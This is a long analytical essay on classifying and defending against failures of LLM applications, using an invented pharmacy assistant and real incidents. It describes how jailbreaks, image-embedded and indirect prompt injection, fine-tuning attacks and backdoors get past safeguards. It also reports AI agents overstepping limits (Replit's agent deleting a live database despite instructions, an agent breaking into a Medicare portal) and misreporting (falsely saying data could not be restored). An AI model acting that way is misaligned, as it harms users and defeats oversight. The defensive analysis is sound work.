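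What needs protecting depends on whose system we mean. When the coding assistant's advice damages a programmer's computer, this is a safety failure for the assistant's deployer, because the computer is part of the outside world. If the programmer works for the invented pharmacy, it is also a security failure for the pharmacy, because an outsider's code is now running inside its systems and may be able to read prescriptions.

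Under the property test, the weakness is a security vulnerability even before anyone registers the name, because an attacker can use it to breach confidentiality and integrity. PhantomRaven also meets the test, whatever its author intended, because its code ran on people's computers and sent out data without their permission.

Treating the invented name as a security problem leads to the better repair. An engineer who regards it as a simple mistake might have the assistant check that each package exists. Like the checksum on the pharmacy's label printer, this check catches accidents but not attacks, because an attacker can register the name and it will then pass. Some of the same researchers later proposed using the registry in training to teach a model which names are invented. An attacker could corrupt this repair too. Churilov notes that if the attacker registers a name first, the training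 will treat it as valid.

Reducing hallucination helps, but models still invent enough package names for attackers to exploit. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval lowered the average share of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. The pharmacy would do better to restrict its programmers and their agents to a list of packages that its staff have reviewed, since an attacker cannot add a package to that list by registering its name.

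### Private data disclosed without an attacker

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug* quotes the company as saying that users might also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The same bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

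OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT's servers used it to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store, instead of querying the main database each time. Requests and answers travelled in order over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request on that connection, possibly from a different user, could receive it.

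This leak has the same classification as the pharmacy assistant's wrong digit, which disclosed a stranger's prescriptions. It was a safety failure by intent and by what needs protecting, but a security failure by the property breached. Treating it as a security failure leads to the right repair. Besides correcting the library, engineers can have the software check that each cached record belongs to the user who requested it. Safety training could not have prevented the leak, because the language model played no part in it. Treating the leak as a security failure also accounts for the possibility that someone might learn to trigger the fault deliberately by cancelling many requests.

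The confidentiality test is less helpful for the ChatGPT conversations that began to appear in search results in the summer of 2025. Users had created public links to these conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them. Some of the conversations were very personal, which suggests that the users who shared them had not understood what the box did. OpenAI soon removed the option.

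Nobody bypassed an access rule in this case, because the software published what its users had formally agreed to publish. A reviewer who looked only for unauthorised access would find nothing to repair. But the exposure could still harm users, so it was a safety failure by the test of what needs protecting. Classifying it that way directs attention to the design of the box. If the invented pharmacy let customers share advice with relatives, it could make the links private and expire them after a week, so that a customer who misread the screen would expose much less.

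### An agent that deletes data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from those that serve real users.

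The deletion was a safety failure by intent, because nobody attacked the agent, and by the test of what needs protecting, because the agent damaged something its user owned. It was a security failure by the property test, because the agent altered data without authority and made it unavailable. An attacker might also have exploited the same access, for example by adding a hidden instruction to a document the agent read, telling it to delete the database.

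Here too, treating the failure as a security problem leads to the stronger fix. Neither Lemkin's instruction nor further training in following instructions could guarantee that the agent would leave the database alone. If the agent's account has no permission to delete live data, ordinary software will reject the request, whether it came from a model's error or an attack. A backup that the agent cannot reach limits the damage if the permissions are wrong.

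The agent's false statement about restoring the data was a hallucination, which needs a different remedy. After such an incident, an engineer should check the logs and the backup system before believing the agent's account.

### Users who defeat safeguards to their own harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, he got past some of its safeguards by presenting his questions as material for fiction, an approach that ChatGPT had suggested. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

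Neither side disputes his death or his long use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged, in general terms, that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. The complaint's claims about what caused his death are allegations, and OpenAI's defence is also one party's account.

The intent criterion is hard to apply to a person in this position. Lin and colleagues define an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, achieve "unauthorized objectives" or disrupt operations. Taken literally, this definition includes anyone who knowingly gets around a refusal. But their examples are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, and a user in distress has little in common with them. Under the other two criteria, the results are the same as for the customer who jailbreaks the pharmacy assistant. The failure is one of security and then safety if classified by what needs protecting,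 and one of safety if classified by the property breached.

Treating this failure as a safety problem leads to a better repair. A company that sees the user as an attacker might block his account, which would protect its guardrail but could leave him alone in a crisis. If it sees him as someone to protect, it will train the model to recognise distress behind a fictional request, keep its replies safe throughout a long conversation and direct him to people who can help. Testers can still borrow from security by presenting dangerous questions as fiction, as a jailbreaker would. They can then judge whether the reply would help someone in danger.

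### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

A deployer can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on common collections of harmless instructions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though to a lesser extent.

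In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Checking each training example for forbidden content may therefore not be enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

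Suppose the invented pharmacy fine-tunes its model on thousands of its pharmacists' polite and helpful replies. Before the training, the model refused 99.9% of requests to explain how to get a sedative illegally, and afterwards it refuses 98%. Most customers who ask once will notice no change. But if the attempts are independent, someone who asks 50 times now has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, up from 5%.

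Judged by intent, this is a safety failure, because the pharmacy meant no harm. If a customer of the developer had deliberately fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, the same weakening of the guardrail would be a security failure. The test of what needs protecting leads to the same classifications, because only the second case involves a malicious outsider. The result of the property test again depends on how integrity is defined. The guardrail is weaker in both cases, but the pharmacy was authorised to change the model, so under a narrow definition nobody has breached the model's integrity.

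Developers can screen customers' uploaded data for harmful examples, which is a reasonable defence against an attacker. Screening does not help the pharmacy, whose data contains none. The pharmacy needs to repeat its refusal tests after each round of fine-tuning and compare the results with those of the original model. This remedy comes from treating the failure as a safety risk, but it would also reveal many deliberate attacks.

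### Agents as intruders

An agent can also break into someone else's system. In June 2026, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance programme. If nobody instructed an agent to break in, the company running it has a safety failure, because its system harmed the outside world without being attacked. Qi and colleagues likewise list uncontrolled "rogue AIs" as a long-term safety concern. The organisation that runs the portal has a security incident, because an outsider got past its access controls.

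Classifying the event by intent could mislead the portal's operator. Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, so an intrusion that no person intended looks like an accident. The operator still has to respond as it would to a human intrusion, by replacing any exposed passwords, finding out which records the agent opened and closing the weakness, which a human attacker might use the next day.

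The company running the agent needs a different repair. It has to stop the agent, find out why it tried to get in, and restrict which outside systems it can reach. Both repairs are necessary, because other agents may try to get into the same portal and this agent may try to get into others.

The invented pharmacy could be the target of an attempted intrusion or responsible for one. A customer's shopping agent might try one customer number after another because it has the wrong one. The pharmacy's login check will protect the records whatever the agent was trying to do. If the pharmacy's own assistant did the same to a doctor's website, it might expose patients' records, and the pharmacy would have to explain the intrusion to the doctor.

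The table gives each criterion's answer for these cases, and the answer that leads to the most useful repair.

| Case | Intent | What needs protecting | Property breached | Answer that leads to the right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker registers an invented package name | Safety for the invention, security for the registration | Safety for the assistant's deployer, security for the company that installs the package | Security | Security: install only reviewed packages |
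| ChatGPT shows other users' data, March 2023 | Safety | Safety | Security | Security: check that each record belongs to the user |
| Search engines list shared chats, 2025 | Safety | Safety | No breach, since users had formally agreed | Safety: redesign the sharing option |
| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Safety | Safety | Security | Security: remove the permission and keep separate backups |
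| User in distress gets past safeguards | Unclear, since the user acts deliberately but is not an attacker | Security for the guardrail, safety for the user | Safety | Safety: recognise distress and direct the user to help |
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals | Safety | Safety | Safety, if integrity requires an unauthorised change | Safety: repeat the tests after fine-tuning |
| Agent enters someone else's system | Safety, if no person intended it | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the system's owner | Security for the system's owner | Both: restrict the agent and close the weakness |

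## How each kind of failure is detected

A deployer can look for failures by testing an application before release and by monitoring it in use. Tests for safety failures mostly sample ordinary use to estimate how often something goes wrong, while tests for security failures mostly search for an input that makes the application fail, because an attacker needs only one such input.

### What a clean sample shows

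Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to the invented pharmacy's assistant, drawn at random from what customers really ask, and find no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such answers is about 0.1%. The result is therefore compatible with up to 1,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million tests with no dangerous answers.

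The bound applies to customers as a whole and can be much higher for a small group. If one customer in 100 takes warfarin, the blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests involve such a customer, so the bound for that group is nearly 10%. The testers can lower it by running another 3,000 tests only with customers who take warfarin, but they have to know beforehand that warfarin matters.

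Small samples are enough to detect a common failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers checked an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. If all 50 pictures of a boss showed a man, a tester could be 95% confident that the generator draws a man for that prompt at least 94% of the time.

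Random sampling will almost never detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, points out that such a model usually works normally, so it passes routine tests. If the trigger is a sequence of three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random three-word string will match it about once in 125 trillion tries. A deployer worried about backdoors has to investigate where the model and its training data came from.

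### What repeated attempts achieve

The failure rate among ordinary customers says little about an attacker's chances, because he chooses his messages. But suppose that his chance is also only 0.1% per attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The result depends heavily on what the attacker can do between attempts and on what the pharmacy does to stop him. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

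| Situation (invented) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5,000 independent attempts at 0.1% each | 99.3% |
| One account, which the pharmacy bans after 100 attempts | 9.5% |
| Ten accounts with 100 attempts each | 63% |
| 500 attempts without learning | 39% |
| 500 attempts, with the chance of success doubling after every 100 | 96% |
| 5,000 repetitions of one idea, when nine ideas in ten never work and the tenth works 1% of the time | 10% |

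A limit of 50 messages a day spreads the attacker's 5,000 attempts over 100 days, which gives the pharmacy time to notice, but it doesn't change his chance of succeeding over all 5,000. A ban lowers that chance only if he finds it hard to open new accounts.

Attackers gain most by adapting. They may learn from a refusal which word caused it, and other people's published jailbreaks give them a better starting point. In the last row of the table, the average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but nine attackers in ten have picked an idea that can never work. If each attacker tried 5,000 different ideas instead, the chance of at least one success would return to 99.3%. A tester who sends one jailbreak thousands of times therefore learns much less than one who varies the method.

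### How Microsoft searches for failures

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products that use generative AI. The team began in 2018 and at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws. A growing share of its work has since dealt with harmful content.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the damage a product could do and work back to the ways someone might cause it. The model's abilities also limit which attacks are worth trying. For example, if a small model cannot read base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, sending it requests in base64 would waste time.

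Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. Academic researchers have built attacks using a model's internal calculations, but these methods take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. One team instead wrote forbidden instructions across a picture and sent it to a model that accepts images and text. The model often followed the instructions in the picture, though it usually refused them when they were sent as text.

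The most effective attacks combined weaknesses in several parts of an application. One of them, which testing the model alone would have missed, began with instructions in a language rare in training text. These instructions got the application to reveal the names of its internal functions. The testers then used indirect prompt injection to make it write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to take users' private data.

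Another product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and a specially made file could make its server send requests to systems that outsiders cannot reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that conventional flaws like this one are usually reproducible and easy to explain, and that an engineer can readily judge their severity. Installing the secure version of FFmpeg removed the flaw, and the product's engineers also cut the program off from the network.

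A tester learns less from a prompt that produces a harmful answer than from a fault in ordinary software. The model may give that answer once in two tries or once in 2,000, the tester may not know which other prompts would do the same, and reviewers may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Jailbreaks and prompt injection share the first two difficulties, although they are attacks. Detection therefore differs more clearly between faults in ordinary software and faults in a model's behaviour than between security risks and safety risks.

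Microsoft's red team uses software called PyRIT to rewrite prompts, run attacks and score the replies. Running an attack many times gives an estimate of how often it works. A benchmark can compare models by giving them all the same fixed questions, but it measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers can find new harms, which benchmark designers can then turn into questions. In one case, Microsoft's team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to build an automated phone-scam system, a risk that an ordinary list of forbidden questions would not have covered.

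The team also poses as users who mean no harm. In several operations, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or someone who talked about self-harm. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately works to get it, yet most research assumes an attacker. They don't give a reason, but ordinary users are more numerous and have no reason to expect the harm.

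These lessons come from a company that tests its own products, and the case studies that illustrate them don't give attack success rates. They are good evidence of where to look for failures, but not of how safe any product is. Respan sensibly advises testers to list which features make each risk possible, and to report any risk they could not reach as untested rather than passed. For example, someone who can only chat with the pharmacy assistant cannot check how its developer collected the training data.

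### Who grades the answers

Testers need to decide which answers count as failures, and mistakes in those decisions affect both kinds of test. Ordinary software can grade some security tests. The pharmacy could add a made-up customer and prescription to its database, attack the assistant, and search all outgoing mail for the customer's name. If the name appears, the attack worked. This check misses leaks that the model has translated or encoded.

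Detecting wrong doses, bad advice and jailbreaks takes judgement. Human graders can provide it, but they are slow and they disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did on roughly a quarter of replies. Graders also need the right background, including knowledge of the relevant language and culture. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in post-training. They caution that this may not hold for languages with less training text, and that translating the questions is not enough because what counts as harmful differs between cultures. The work can also distress graders, who may read disturbing text for hours.

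Content classifiers are cheaper, but even accurate ones give mostly false alarms when failures are rare. They also detect only the categories their developers trained them on.

A model judge is a language model that assesses an answer against written criteria. It is more flexible than a classifier because the tester can change the criteria without retraining the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team had to ask experts. A pharmacy could therefore rely on a model judge to find insults, but pharmacists should check its verdicts on drug interactions.

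To measure how many errors a judge misses, the pharmacy could plant 200 answers that its pharmacists know are dangerous. If the judge catches 160, it detects 80% of them. If this judge then reports no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The true bound may be higher, because errors that pharmacists invent may be easier to spot than the model's own.

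False alarms particularly distort measured attack success rates. If a tester makes 10,000 attempts, ten succeed, and the judge also counts 1% of the failed attempts as successes, the tester will report about 110 successes, eleven times the true number. Before publishing a rate that low, someone should read the replies the judge counted as successes. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Wei and colleagues count any reply that addresses the forbidden request, while Anthropic's tests required a certain amount of correct detail.

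### Whether one good score predicts the other

*Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which Giskard published in December 2025, tests the same models for hallucination, bias, harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks. Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need more testing. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance supported the research, but Google's models did badly on the jailbreak tests, which is some evidence that the funding did not shape the results.

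Giskard tested resistance to jailbreaking with published attack methods. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted less than 50%, and some as little as 27%. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Small models did better against encoded requests, but Giskard thinks this is because they could not decode the requests, a limitation Microsoft's testers also describe.

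Neither 75% nor 27% resistance would stop a persistent attacker. If these rates applied to independent attempts by one person, the attacker would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries against the more resistant model, and a 93% chance in two tries against the less resistant one.

Anthropic's models again did best on harmful content, while OpenAI's were catching up and other developers' models lagged behind. Reasoning models did better both on harmful content and on jailbreaks that disguise a request as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Giskard cautions that other changes in training may explain the improvement.

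Factuality had not improved in the newest flagship models, even where they refused harmful requests more often. Bias showed a different pattern, partly because of how Giskard measures it. The test checks whether a model identifies the stereotypes in its own writing. A model that writes only about female nurses and then denies that this is a stereotype is consistent, so it scores well. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. Bias scores did not vary with a model's size, reasoning ability or popularity with users.

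A plausible explanation is that resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests both depend on safety training, while factuality depends more on what the model has learned and on whether its answers acknowledge gaps in that knowledge. The evidence is limited, because the models come from only eight developers and Giskard's article gives no correlation between the four scores. The article also contradicts itself on whether more capable models resist encoded attacks better or worse. Still, factuality differs clearly enough from the other results that the pharmacy should not assume a model chosen for its jailbreak score will get doses right.

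Testers can measure the effect of an attack more directly by sending each forbidden request twice, once plainly and once disguised by a jailbreak. Suppose that model A answers 1% of the plain requests and 30% of the disguised ones, while model B answers 3% and 10%. If h is the share of people who disguise their forbidden requests, the shares of such requests that the models answer are:

model A: 1% + 29% × h

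model B: 3% + 7% × h

Model A does better when h is below about 9%. The pharmacy might prefer A because few of its users know any jailbreaks. A service that attracts people who trade jailbreaks might prefer B, although a determined person will eventually jailbreak either model.

### The record of incidents

Tests reveal what an application can do wrong, and incident records add evidence of what has actually gone wrong. In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its ten most important risks for applications built on language models. In earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners ranked the risks by vote. For the new edition, the project also checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

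The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that it had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The project leaders gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter, so that one noisy year of data could not outweigh the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the vote and the incident data differed.

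| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or independence than an agent needs | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

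OWASP's misinformation category covers false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, a program or an agent, so it includes most harmful hallucinations. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

The published weights do not fully explain the ranking. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would score at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If disclosure came second on both measures, it would score 2 and rank first. Either prompt injection had a large lead in votes, or OWASP combined the measures in some other way.

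#### Why prompt injection seems rare

OWASP argues that few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because teams "fight injection hard", in a document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). EchoLeak is consistent with this explanation, since researchers found the flaw in Microsoft's assistant and the company fixed it before anyone is known to have exploited it.

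The explanation is reasonable, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if the risk were rare and unimportant. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know how many attacks defences had blocked, or how often attacks succeed against applications without defences. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' methods are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that defences keep the count low, unless most of the protection comes from the software around the model.

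Classification may also lower the count of prompt injection incidents. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while disclosure and excessive agency are outcomes. If an instruction hidden in an email makes an assistant send out private files, a classifier that assigns each incident to a single category could reasonably label it disclosure. Injection attacks could also be counted as excessive agency, which according to Respan covers damaging actions regardless of what caused them.

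Some attacks are never recorded in a database. A company that loses data to a hidden instruction may not notice, or may prefer not to publish the details. Missing details matter because the project left 1,075 incidents unsorted, about 14% of the total. If all of them were prompt injection, which is an extreme assumption, prompt injection would be among the top seven risks by number of incidents alone.

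#### Why misinformation seems common

The choice of databases affects the count for misinformation. A vulnerability database lists product flaws that someone could exploit, so it would rarely include a drug dose invented by a model. A database of AI harms is more likely to include it. If 1% of 6,000 vulnerability records and 60% of 1,000 harm records concerned misinformation, the total would be 660. Adding another 1,000 harm records with the same share would nearly double the total to 1,260, even if misinformation had not become more common.

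Some false statements are more likely to be recorded than others. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has a reason to find the mistake, and a judge may describe it in a public decision. A customer who takes six tablets instead of four because a chatbot gave the wrong dose may recover without telling anyone. Incident records therefore probably overrepresent courtroom hallucinations relative to medical ones.

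Despite these problems, the incident record is good evidence that misinformation causes trouble often enough to deserve more attention than practitioners gave it, but it does little to show that prompt injection is harmless. Advait Patel, who created one of OWASP's security tools, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents reflect what has already caused harm. Security practitioners worry about the worst an attacker might do, so it is unsurprising that the two rankings differ. Neither ranking gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

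### What monitoring can see

After release, complaints and corrections are the pharmacy's best evidence of safety failures. A customer may point out that the leaflet gives a different limit, or a pharmacist may correct the assistant's advice at the counter. These reports come late, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

The pharmacy can estimate how many errors it is missing by comparing two independent detection methods. Suppose that in a month complaints reveal 20 wrong doses, software that compares answers with leaflets finds 40, and eight errors appear on both lists. The software found eight of the 20 errors that customers noticed, or 40%. If it found 40% of all errors, there were about 100. The two methods together found 52, so they missed about 48. The true number is probably higher, because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists, which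 makes the 40% estimate too high.

Attackers leave different traces. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, Meiri (2026) writes that attackers increasingly explore an application before they attack it, finding out which tools it has, what information each tool expects and which requests it refuses. In the pharmacy's log, this might appear as questions about the assistant's functions, followed by a series of refused requests. Akamai has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a product that looks for such behaviour, but the advice agrees with David C's recommendation to watch for failed tool requests.

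Counting refusals per account gives far fewer false alarms than reacting to each one. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate messages, and the refusals are independent, only about one in 100,000 ordinary customers who send five messages will have three or more refused. A limit of three refusals will therefore flag few ordinary customers and still catch someone trying 50 versions of a jailbreak. But it will also flag a parent who keeps rewording an urgent question about an overdose, so an automatic ban would be dangerous. An attacker can also make 5,000 attempts without reaching the limit by sending two messages from each of 2,500 accounts.

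Unusual data access or transfers can reveal an attack that looked innocent in the conversation. The pharmacy could raise an alarm if one login leads to lookups of several customers' records, or if the mail tool is directed to an address that is not in the customer's account. These alarms also catch accidents, such as the model miscopying a customer number.

A sudden rise in computing costs is another sign of either an accident or an attack. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, explains that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An attacker may do this to run up the bill, or the agent may be stuck in a loop. A cost alarm should stop the agent in either case, and an engineer can look for the cause afterwards.

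Some attacks leave nothing in the application's records. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by Weiss and others on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which both sent their answers over the network in encrypted pieces. The encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, and from the lengths the researchers could accurately reconstruct answers and infer what people had asked in private. An eavesdropper who did this to the pharmacy would never send the assistant a message, so its logs would contain only ordinary conversations. To find the weakness, an engineer has to examine how the application sends its data.

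## Remedies that act on several risks, and where they conflict

Some remedies make a failure less frequent, while others remove the access that makes it possible. This difference matters most when someone is trying to cause the failure.

Suppose a certain wording makes the invented pharmacy's assistant disclose a stranger's record in 1% of attempts, and further training lowers this to 0.1%. If 1,000 customers a year happen to use the wording, disclosures fall from ten a year to one. An attacker who sends it once a second would need about 17 minutes on average to obtain a record, up from less than two. The training therefore prevents most accidental disclosures but delays the attacker by only about 15 minutes.

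The chain could instead remove the lookup tool, so that nobody could get a record through it, but the assistant could then no longer answer questions about prescriptions. Tying the tool to the customer's login would block fewer legitimate questions, though a woman who collects her father's tablets could no longer ask about them unless the chain had recorded his permission.

Remedies that only lower an error rate are still worth using. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with attackers may neglect simple measures because a determined attacker could bypass them. Their example is the watermark, a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text. An attacker can remove a watermark by rewording the text, but it helps when nobody is trying to remove it.

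### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each user, program and component only the access it needs for its current task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents. The pharmacy would decide which tools the assistant can see, whether the current step needs one of them, and which customer number or mail address it may use. It would also limit how much of a record the lookup tool returns and what access the assistant can pass on to another agent.

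*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces least privilege with rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent works. Ordinary software blocks any call the rules do not allow, and a logic solver checks each revision. A revision that only narrows the agent's access takes effect at once, but one that widens it needs approval. If an instruction hidden in a leaflet led the model to propose a rule allowing mail to a stranger, the solver would detect the wider access.

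Progent lowered the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another collection of attack tests. These figures come from a setting that automatically approves every revision to the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every revision that widened access, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed review. For *Bounded Agents* (2026), another team reran Progent on AgentDojo with handwritten rules, and again no attack succeeded. While under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, so stopping an attack does not ensure that the user's task gets done.

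Least privilege also limits accidents, because agents often use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools that had narrow access and three that had broad access, and any of the six could complete it. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, without any attack. When the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Telling models to prefer narrow tools had only a limited effect when tools failed.

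Strict limits can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested software that let a banking agent pay only recipients on an approved list. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested, because the list blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The list stopped seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, but no attack fully succeeded even without the list. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition, so the size of the drop in completed tasks is uncertain.

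Least privilege does not prevent harm that consists only of text. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change an agent's answer without triggering a dangerous tool call. The pharmacy assistant could therefore obey every access rule and still give a wrong dose, insult a customer or explain how to get a sedative illegally.

### Human approval and fatigue

An application can ask a person to approve an action before it takes effect. This can stop both mistakes and attacks, but only if the person notices them.

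Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human approval in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked permission before running commands, and partway through each session the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

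An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who were. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The classifier makes mistakes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

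People were more careful in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 actions to review, each described in plain language.

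Another group in Yan's study first set general rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group instead of placing them at random, which weakens the comparison.

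Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests.

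Approval requests should therefore be rare and should state what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation when it would be hard to undo. If the invented pharmacy sends 2,000 emails a day, reviewing each for ten seconds would take a pharmacist more than five and a half hours. Reviewing only the 20 that recommend a medicine to someone with a risky prescription would take 40 minutes, even at two minutes each.

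The chain should also test whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals. It also recommends inserting deliberately wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, while blocking the resulting actions. If a pharmacist approves the wrong proposals in two seconds, the chain should not count the approval as a safeguard.

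### Output checks, limits and reversible actions

An application should check a model's output before passing it to another program, because the program will usually act even on an answer that a person may notice makes no sense. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, got NVIDIA's research assistant to write malicious script code into a report. If a website displayed such a report without removing the code, the reader's browser might run it.

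The pharmacy can send mail as plain text and compare doses with the leaflet. Both measures work the same way whether an error or an attack produced the output, but they miss errors that have the right form, such as the correct limit for the wrong medicine.

Limits on rate and spending reduce the damage from repeated failures, but they don't prevent a single failure such as one wrong dose. They stop an agent stuck in a loop and slow someone copying records. The system in *aiAuthZ* counts only the calls it allows, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with rejected requests. But if the pharmacy chain sets one spending limit of $500 a day for the whole assistant, someone could spend it all by nine in the morning and shut out every other customer, so the chain also needs a limit for each account.

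Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a failure. The pharmacy could hold each email for ten minutes so that the customer or an alarm could cancel it, and it could keep deleted records for a month. But a disclosure cannot be undone once a stranger has read the prescription, so for this risk prevention matters more than reversibility.

### Staged release and rollback

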